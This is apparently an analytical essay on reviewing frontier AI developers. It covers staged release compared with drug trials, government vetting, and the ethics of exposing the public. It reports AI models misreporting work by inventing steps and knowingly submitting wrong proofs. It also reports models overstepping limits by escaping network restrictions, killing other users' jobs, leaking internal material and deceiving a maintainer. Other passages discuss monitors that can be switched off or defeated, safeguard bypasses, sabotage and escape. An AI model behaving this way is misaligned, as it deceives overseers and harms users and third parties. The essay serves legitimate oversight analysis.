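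Even a reviewer with full access can see only what a company has recorded. Anthropic uses AI to monitor its models' internal work, and Mowshowitz reports that staff then read about 50 of the most worrying records a week. Some use goes unmonitored, and the company knows of simple ways to switch the monitoring off. A METR employee who tried to defeat the system found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. On the contractor platforms, the logs were off too, so a reviewer who asked for records of filter failures would have found none.

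### Who the reviewers answer to

Under Anthropic's rules for a formal outside review, reviewers can have no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there, and should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. They may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. But none of METR's reviews was compulsory, and their terms varied. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and they changed only minor points after its comments. They expected future reviews to have different terms.

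The August report also included a review by Claude, which had excellent access but no independence. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft section on misalignment left out or misrepresented anything. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes, and Claude began by acknowledging its conflict of interest. Claude criticised one section as too reassuring and objected that Anthropic had removed an incident that was among the most informative about whether its models were aligned. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair but published the report without fully addressing them. An AI reviewer can read far more than a person, but a company cannot rely on a model to judge its own trustworthiness.

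Outside reviewers also depend on employees who know what is worth showing them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (October 2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its rules on sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns.

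The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, even though talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

The public facts do not show which account is right. A company can have good reasons to control what its staff tell outsiders, and a real breach would be serious. But whatever happened in this case, employees will probably say less if they think a misjudged message to an evaluator could get them fired. California's law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

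*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. This carries out part of a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. Each company will hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep its client happy. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to audit against.

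### Who can stop the work

None of these reviewers can halt a training run or a release. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. The company's directors and the Trust must approve a report only when Anthropic justifies its decision largely by comparing its risks with those of competitors. When METR found that part of the February report did not support its conclusion, Anthropic agreed to revise the text. But METR thought the risk was very low, so this did not test whether an outside objection could stop a training run or a release.

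A company can still pause voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, its chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) attributes the decision to Amodei, who could presumably reverse it himself.

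Governments have more power, but they can't always stop a model. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This could protect people from a model already on sale in Europe, but would help much less with one that a company keeps for its own staff, such as the unreleased model in Anthropic's August report that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

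### What is not yet known

Some of the worst problems were found only after one company's disclosure prompted another to look. Anthropic had not noticed that its models were breaking into real systems during tests until OpenAI's security incident led it to search its old records. This suggests that reporting incidents promptly may uncover more problems than scheduled reviews do, because other developers learn what to look for. But the evidence is a handful of cases that the companies chose to publish, and the number of unpublished cases is unknown.

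There is also no public evidence that a periodic risk report has caused a developer to cancel or delay a release. The Next Web notes that no competitor has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its failed safeguards. That may be because competitors have better safeguards or because they haven't checked theirs for failures.

California's reports should eventually help, but developers send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

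## Whether staged review would catch the danger in time

Continuing review and periodic risk reports both examine work that is already going ahead. Staged review holds back the next part of the work until somebody approves it, so it is the kind of review most likely to satisfy premise 4, that repeated review would reveal harms in time to act. Drug companies have worked this way for decades, and two trials that went badly wrong can help us judge how well it might work for AI.

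### How a drug trial limits exposure

After animal tests, a new drug usually goes through three phases of trials before a regulator decides whether to approve it. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a dose that people can tolerate. In phase 2, researchers give the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in roughly 300 to 3,000 patients. In phase 4, companies may continue to study the drug after approval.

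By the FDA's rough figures, about 70% of drugs get through phase 1, a third of those get through phase 2, and 25 to 30% of the remainder get through phase 3, so fewer than one in ten pass all three. Many of the others fail because they don't work, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often trials catch dangers. But a drug company knows from the start that it will probably have to abandon the product at some phase.

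Phase 1 contains smaller stages, like those of the sleeping-pill trial, in which each small group takes a higher dose than the last. If the drug is harmful, the researchers hope to see mild symptoms in a few people before anyone takes a dangerous amount. They don't have to predict what the harm will be, but it has to appear at a low dose and soon enough for them to react.

### TGN1412

In March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412 at a private research unit in a London hospital. TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. The UK drug regulator and an ethics committee had approved the plan. Six men received the drug and two received a placebo.

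In a phase 1 trial of the antibody TGN1412, staff started a new infusion about every ten minutes. Suntharalingam and colleagues (2006), who treated the volunteers, report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* that all six men who got the drug had a violent immune reaction within 90 minutes of the infusion. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys, but all six survived.

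The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that monkeys had tolerated. Scientists at a British government laboratory later found that the monkeys lacked the drug's target on the type of immune cell that probably caused the reaction in people, so the animal tests were falsely reassuring. A specialist might still have been suspicious, because later calculations suggested that even this dose would occupy about 90% of the drug's targets in the body.

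Staff could have protected most of the volunteers without working this out. If they had treated one man a day, the first would have fallen ill before the next infusion, and the trial would have injured one person instead of six. This would have delayed the company by about a week. An expert group that the British government set up after the trial recommended leaving time for observation between volunteers in such studies.

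### BIA 10-2474

In January 2016 in Rennes, France, the research company Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474, an experimental drug for conditions such as pain. It had increased the dose in steps. *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase* (Kerbrat et al., 2016) reports that 84 volunteers had already taken the drug without a serious reaction. Some had taken a single dose of up to 100 mg, and others up to 20 mg a day for ten days.

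Six people in the next group took 50 mg a day. On the fifth day one of them became ill and went to hospital, where he died a week later. Several others in the group developed neurological symptoms.

The earlier results gave little sign of the danger. Volunteers had tolerated 100 mg at once and 200 mg spread over ten days, but 250 mg over five days was fatal. An expert committee convened by the French drug regulator criticised the jump from 20 to 50 mg a day, since earlier steps had mostly doubled the dose. It also noted that much smaller doses already blocked nearly all of the drug's target enzyme. A step to 40 mg would have been more cautious, but nobody knows whether it would have produced milder symptoms as a warning or the same disaster.

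Treating one new volunteer a day would have worked in London, but it would have done little in Rennes because the harm took five days to appear. One volunteer would have had to complete most of the course before the others began. Biotrial also reacted slowly. Staff gave the other volunteers their next dose the morning after the first went to hospital, and French government inspectors criticised the company for not first telling those volunteers what had happened.

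### Stages for a frontier model

The two trials suggest that stages protect people only under certain conditions:

- exposure grows gradually;
- the results of one stage are a reasonable guide to the next;
- reviewers have time to look before the next stage begins;
- somebody can reverse a bad result, or at least stop it spreading;
- the people running the work treat those they expose fairly.

In the London trial, staff had no time to check for signs of danger. In Rennes, the results at lower doses poorly predicted the effects of the next dose, and staff did not act on the warning they eventually got.

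A frontier model has natural stages too, although developers often run them together.

| Stage | Who or what the model can affect | What reviewers can learn | What a refusal at the next gate cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Nobody | The plan, some forecasts and the state of the developer's security | Nothing has happened yet |
| During training | The machines it trains on, and outsiders if containment fails | Its loss, its growing skills and any misbehaviour in training tasks | A theft of the weights |
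| Internal deployment | Staff, company systems and the next model | How it behaves in long, real tasks | Flaws it has left in code or data |
| Limited release | Chosen customers and the people their work affects | How it behaves in unfamiliar settings | Harm to those people |
| General release | Almost anyone | Rare failures, misuse and effects of mass use | Almost anything, if the weights are public |

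A drug trial can raise the dose while keeping most other things the same, but an AI model has no single dose. Developers can increase the number of users, the length of tasks, the tools a model can use or how much it does without supervision. If they increase all of these at one gate, the next stage may be a much bigger step than the number of users suggests. A cautious plan would raise one at a time, much as a drug trial doesn't normally double the dose and switch from healthy volunteers to sick children at once.

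### What a gradual release can reveal

Suppose again that a model does something seriously harmful in one conversation in a million, and that its developer releases it in three steps.

| Stage | Conversations | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Limited release | 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| General release | 100 million | Almost certain | 100 |

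The model has about a 36% chance of reaching general release without a single failure. Extending the limited release to 3 million conversations would cut this to about 5%. But if people notice only one failure in ten, the chance of learning about the problem from a million conversations falls from 63% to about 10%.

Even when the earlier stages miss a failure, a gradual release can limit the damage, because the developer needs time to react. The average number of further failures before the developer stops the model is approximately

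*p* × *v* × *d*

where *p* is the failure rate per conversation, *v* is the number of conversations a day, and *d* is the number of days between the first failure and the halt. At one failure per million and a delay of five days, a model with 1 million conversations a day would fail about five more times. With 100 million a day, it would fail about 500 more times.

The spacing of volunteers in London mattered for the same reason. Staff exposed a new person every ten minutes to a danger that took an hour or more to become obvious. By then, they had exposed everyone or nearly everyone. A developer that goes from a thousand customers to the whole world overnight takes a similar risk. If the developer took two months to notice a problem, as Anthropic did with the false police tip, even a release that doubled its users every week would have grown about 400-fold in that time.

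### Whether one stage predicts the next

More conversations help only if they resemble later ones. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that maintain important software and restricted them to cybersecurity work. A million conversations about software flaws would reveal little about how a model treats a lonely teenager. The restriction made sense given the model's skill at cyberattacks, but it limited what the company could learn about a general release.

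The model's earlier stages were also an imperfect guide to its later behaviour. During training, Anthropic used automated tools to review several hundred thousand records of the model's work. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions and reach the internet, usually to find a shortcut to its task, and it succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic was concerned but could not tell how this behaviour would carry over to real use.

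After staff began using the model, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single test job, and it shut down all similar jobs, including those of other users. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public website, which the user had not wanted. A small pilot in which some outside partners tried early versions produced no reports of serious incidents of this kind. The lack of reports was weak evidence that the model was safe, because a larger group was having trouble with similar versions.

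A good result at one stage can also make the next more dangerous. Anthropic compares Mythos Preview to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger by leading harder climbs. Because the model seemed reliable, staff gave it more access than earlier models and checked its work less often. Doctors would be slower to stop monitoring patients on an equally reliable drug.

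Evidence from earlier models can help reviewers assess a new one, but it is less useful when the new model is a bigger step than usual. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic gave its experience with previous models less weight for this reason. Past experience is therefore least relevant when a model has improved the most, which is also when reviewers most need it.

One advantage of real use over tests is that a model has less reason to behave as if it is being tested. Anthropic calls evidence from monitored internal use "inherently immune" to that problem, which is slightly too strong because models sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. Internal use still gave the company better information than its tests had, and the worst behaviours it found in the early pilot came from complex work inside the company.

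### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview's progress worried the company enough that, for 24 hours, it limited the first deployable version to a small testing group and kept it out of the internal tools in which models work on their own.

Specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and security ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. They tried to persuade the model to steal its own weights, checked whether it was hiding its abilities, and replayed a week of real requests from the company's programmers. They also tested a version of the model after suppressing the internal signs that it recognised a test. They then combined their findings into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the restriction.

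The team found no sign that the model consistently pursued its own goals, and recommended internal deployment. It also noticed that the model sometimes invented steps it had not completed or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. Staff began using the model more widely on 24 February 2026.

The Institute for Security and Technology's analysis noted that the most concerning behaviour appeared after that. Anthropic's account gives several reasons the review missed it. The automated tester struggled to imitate very long sessions convincingly, and many of the worst behaviours were too rare to appear in a small sample. The small testing group limited the variety of work the model did, and the short deadline encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. Anthropic later concluded that it should have rehearsed the tests on an earlier version.

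Most of these problems arise because restricting a model to a few people limits what anyone can find out as well as the harm it can do. If company-wide use would produce one serious incident a day, a testing group doing 2% as much work would have only about a 2% chance of seeing one in 24 hours. The group could improve its chances by choosing difficult tasks, but it would have to guess which tasks were difficult.

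Internal deployment still worked fairly well as a review stage. About six weeks passed between the start of wider internal use and the public announcement on 7 April. In that time, Anthropic discovered the behaviour and added training tasks that penalised it, and it believes the final version is much better. It also learned how skilled the model was at cyberattacks and decided against a general release. Most of the known damage was to the company itself, although outside partners had used some of the early versions.

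This moderately supports premise 4. Reviewers who relied only on the 24-hour test would have missed the problem, but those who examined six weeks of monitored use could have seen it before the public was exposed. A more dangerous model, however, might have caused harm before the six weeks were over. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first let staff use them.

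The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that developers should rely less on tests before deployment and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. The internal incidents are good evidence for that, as long as the monitoring starts before the model has much access. If it starts later, the company would learn of the danger only from damage already done.

### A two-week wait

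Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic announced a longer pause at a different stage in November 2026. The company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research intended to make future models more capable. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, presents it as a small step towards preventing a model from building better versions of itself without human guidance.

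The longest run in Anthropic's 2026 security incidents lasted 34 hours, and fourteen days is enough time for almost ten consecutive runs of that length. If staff could use the model for less sensitive work under close monitoring during that time, the company would also have two weeks of real use to examine before it let the model help build a successor.

However, a delay works as a review only if someone examines the model during it and then decides whether to proceed. The announced commitment sets the length of the delay, but to make it a staged review, Anthropic would also need to say which results would extend it and who could extend it.

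Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effects of both versions using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. If developers applied the rule to every improvement from January 2027, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. A 14-day wait throughout the same period would delay it by about two weeks. Lifland warns that the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain.

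By the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pre-training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, probably because the company's other research continued. The two-week wait may therefore matter more if Anthropic keeps it in place. Lifland supports the idea but thinks even 90 days is too short, and would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown. These forecasts do not address whether reviewers could learn enough in the time available, which is the more immediate question for staged review.

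### Steps that nobody can take back

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest irreversible step, since the developer cannot withdraw other people's copies. Publishing them after a limited release that went well is therefore a much larger step than opening the same hosted model to more customers, even if both expose the same number of people at first.

Theft can produce the same result without anyone choosing it, so security has to be in place before training, when the board knows least about what the model will be able to do. If the board waits for test results before deciding how much security is necessary, someone may steal the model first.

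Internal deployment is a less obvious point of no return, because the company can still stop using the model. But it can't always undo what the model has done. Anthropic's risk update covers ways a model could sabotage safety research, hide flaws in code or corrupt the data used to train later models. A model capable of doing these things undetected could cause damage that remains after the company switches it off. Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, although higher than for its earlier models.

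Less dramatic effects already pass from one model to the next. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from records of older Claude models at work, and those models had learned from still older ones. Some of the earliest models in this chain had incentives to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. Anthropic says this is the main indirect influence that it knows of on how Mythos Preview presents its reasoning. Later models would keep what they had learned from an old model even if Anthropic withdrew that model from its products.

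Anthropic also found that a technical error had given its scoring software access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. This could teach a model to make its reasoning look acceptable, although the company does not know how large the effect was. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A fault in a shared training process can therefore get through the staged reviews of several models before anyone finds it.

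### Government vetting before release

By 2026, the US government had begun to screen new models, but mainly just before release. An executive order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before public release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The arrangement is voluntary. The White House finished a framework for testing the models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

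Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the review can really block a release. The government may have good reasons not to publish tests that a developer could train a model to pass, or details that would help an attacker. But it could publish who makes the decision, how long the review takes and what happens if a model fails. A developer that doesn't know the criteria cannot easily prepare for them, and the public cannot tell whether a release means the model passed.

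Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported in August that the plan would not cover some cheaper models whose weights anyone can download. These models may well be less capable than the best closed ones, but missing a danger in them would be the hardest mistake to correct, because nobody can recall them once they have been downloaded.

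The government also showed that it could act after release. Anthropic had released one new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because of its powerful capabilities. On 12 June 2026, an export control directive effectively suspended access to Fable 5 worldwide. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, says that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in the model's earlier safety tests. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed.

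This case shows a late warning leading to a quick halt, as premise 4 requires, but it is a poor example of review. Sexton doubts that officials would have treated a similar flaw in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same way, and argues that decisions based on personal contacts can look political even when they are not. A board that can stop anything for any reason may stop a dangerous model, but it gives developers little reason to report problems and may let through a model from a company it likes.

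Staffing and independence are also problems. Companies can submit models to a Commerce Department testing centre, which Sexton says had a budget of only $15 million. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The centre needs independence for the same reason a trial's monitoring board does.

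Other countries' reviewers can lose time as well. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them. The two governments could test for different dangers at the same time. If they test one after the other, each may have less time before release, and people in Britain could be exposed to a model that their government had barely examined.

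Several proposals would make vetting compulsory in the United States. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. His later proposals would require a company to assess the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or deploy one internally. The government could block training, internal deployment or release. These checks would come early enough to help prevent theft and internal sabotage.

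The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants the rules to cover internal deployment. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that senior officials be able to order a halt to a model's development or use in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Officials could therefore act before they had complete evidence, but would have to produce some soon afterwards.

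Lifland agrees that governments should be able to block models, but expects disputed judgements under any procedure because nobody can yet measure the risks well. A clear procedure would still help, because it could specify which results require a halt and what happens by default when results are unclear. In drug trials, for example, disagreement among reviewers does not by default lead to a higher dose for the next group.

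### Treating the public as test subjects

The fairness of staged review depends partly on whether an early decision can be corrected. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma in which people can easily change a technology while it is new but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, many people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Advance review of a frontier model happens while the model is easy to change but its harms are poorly understood, and review after general release has the opposite problem.

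Staged review is meant to find a point when reviewers know enough to judge the danger and can still act on it, but such a point may not always exist. For example, if a capability first becomes visible when a model can already escape the company's control, reviewers would have no good opportunity to stop it. Collingridge advised favouring technologies that remain easy to correct and keeping alternatives available. For AI, that would mean hosting a model before publishing its weights, and discouraging hospitals or power companies from relying on it until they could manage without it.

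The philosopher Ibo van de Poel applies research ethics to this situation. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he argues that introducing a technology whose effects are poorly understood is a kind of experiment on society. He proposes 16 conditions for judging whether such an experiment is acceptable:

- To limit harm, the experimenters should have no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. They should monitor the results, contain the risks, increase the scale deliberately, and be able and willing to change course or stop. They should also avoid making society dependent on the technology or less able to recover from shocks.
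- To do good, they should have reasonable grounds to expect social benefits, and everyone should know who is responsible for what.
- To respect people's choices, they should inform those affected, let them influence the experiment and allow them to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve it.
- To be just, they should protect vulnerable people and share the dangers and benefits fairly. If they cannot reverse harm, they should compensate for it.

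The limited release of Mythos Preview met several conditions in the first group reasonably well. Anthropic increased the scale deliberately, monitored its own use, and could have withdrawn the model because it was hosted. The release met the conditions about choice less well. Anthropic's staff and partners could know that they were using an experimental model, but people whose systems it might affect could not all know or withdraw, and no elected body had approved the release.

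It is harder to say whether the benefits and dangers were shared fairly. Giving the model first to organisations that maintain widely used software could protect many people, including those who have never heard of it. Sexton recommends a similar order, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. But a small hospital with its own unusual software might get no help and still face attackers if the model's skills spread. A fair plan would also give some early help to people who are easy to overlook.

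The main objection to treating the public as participants in an experiment is that they never agreed to take part. The volunteers in London signed consent forms and received about £2,000 each, whereas the maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive in July 2026 had neither consented nor been paid. Releasing a model in stages exposes fewer people, but still without their consent.

One reply is that individual consent is unworkable for a technology that can affect everyone, because a single refusal would stop it. Societies permit cars, for example, without every pedestrian's consent. Van de Poel therefore relies on democratic approval, and on people being informed, having influence and being able to withdraw. These protections are a reasonable substitute for individual consent only if they exist in practice. Voters have little to approve when review is voluntary and its framework is unpublished,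 and someone whose bank uses an AI model may not be able to withdraw from it.

The comparison with cars also favors AI, because a pedestrian knows roughly what a car can do, while someone asked to accept a frontier model before training would be agreeing to capabilities that nobody can describe. A legislature would be in the same position, so nobody can give fully informed approval at the beginning. Approval at each stage could be better informed if the developer publishes what it has learned and refusal remains possible. Volunteers in a drug trial should likewise be told about new findings that might change their minds, so the failure to warn the remaining volunteers in Rennes was an ethical failure as well as a medical one.

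Approval by one country's government would leave out people elsewhere. The US Congress could vote on an American model at every stage of review, but a programmer in Brazil whose project the model attacked would have had no say. An international body could give such people some representation. Until one exists, a developer could at least keep early versions away from strangers' systems and pay for any damage if that failed.
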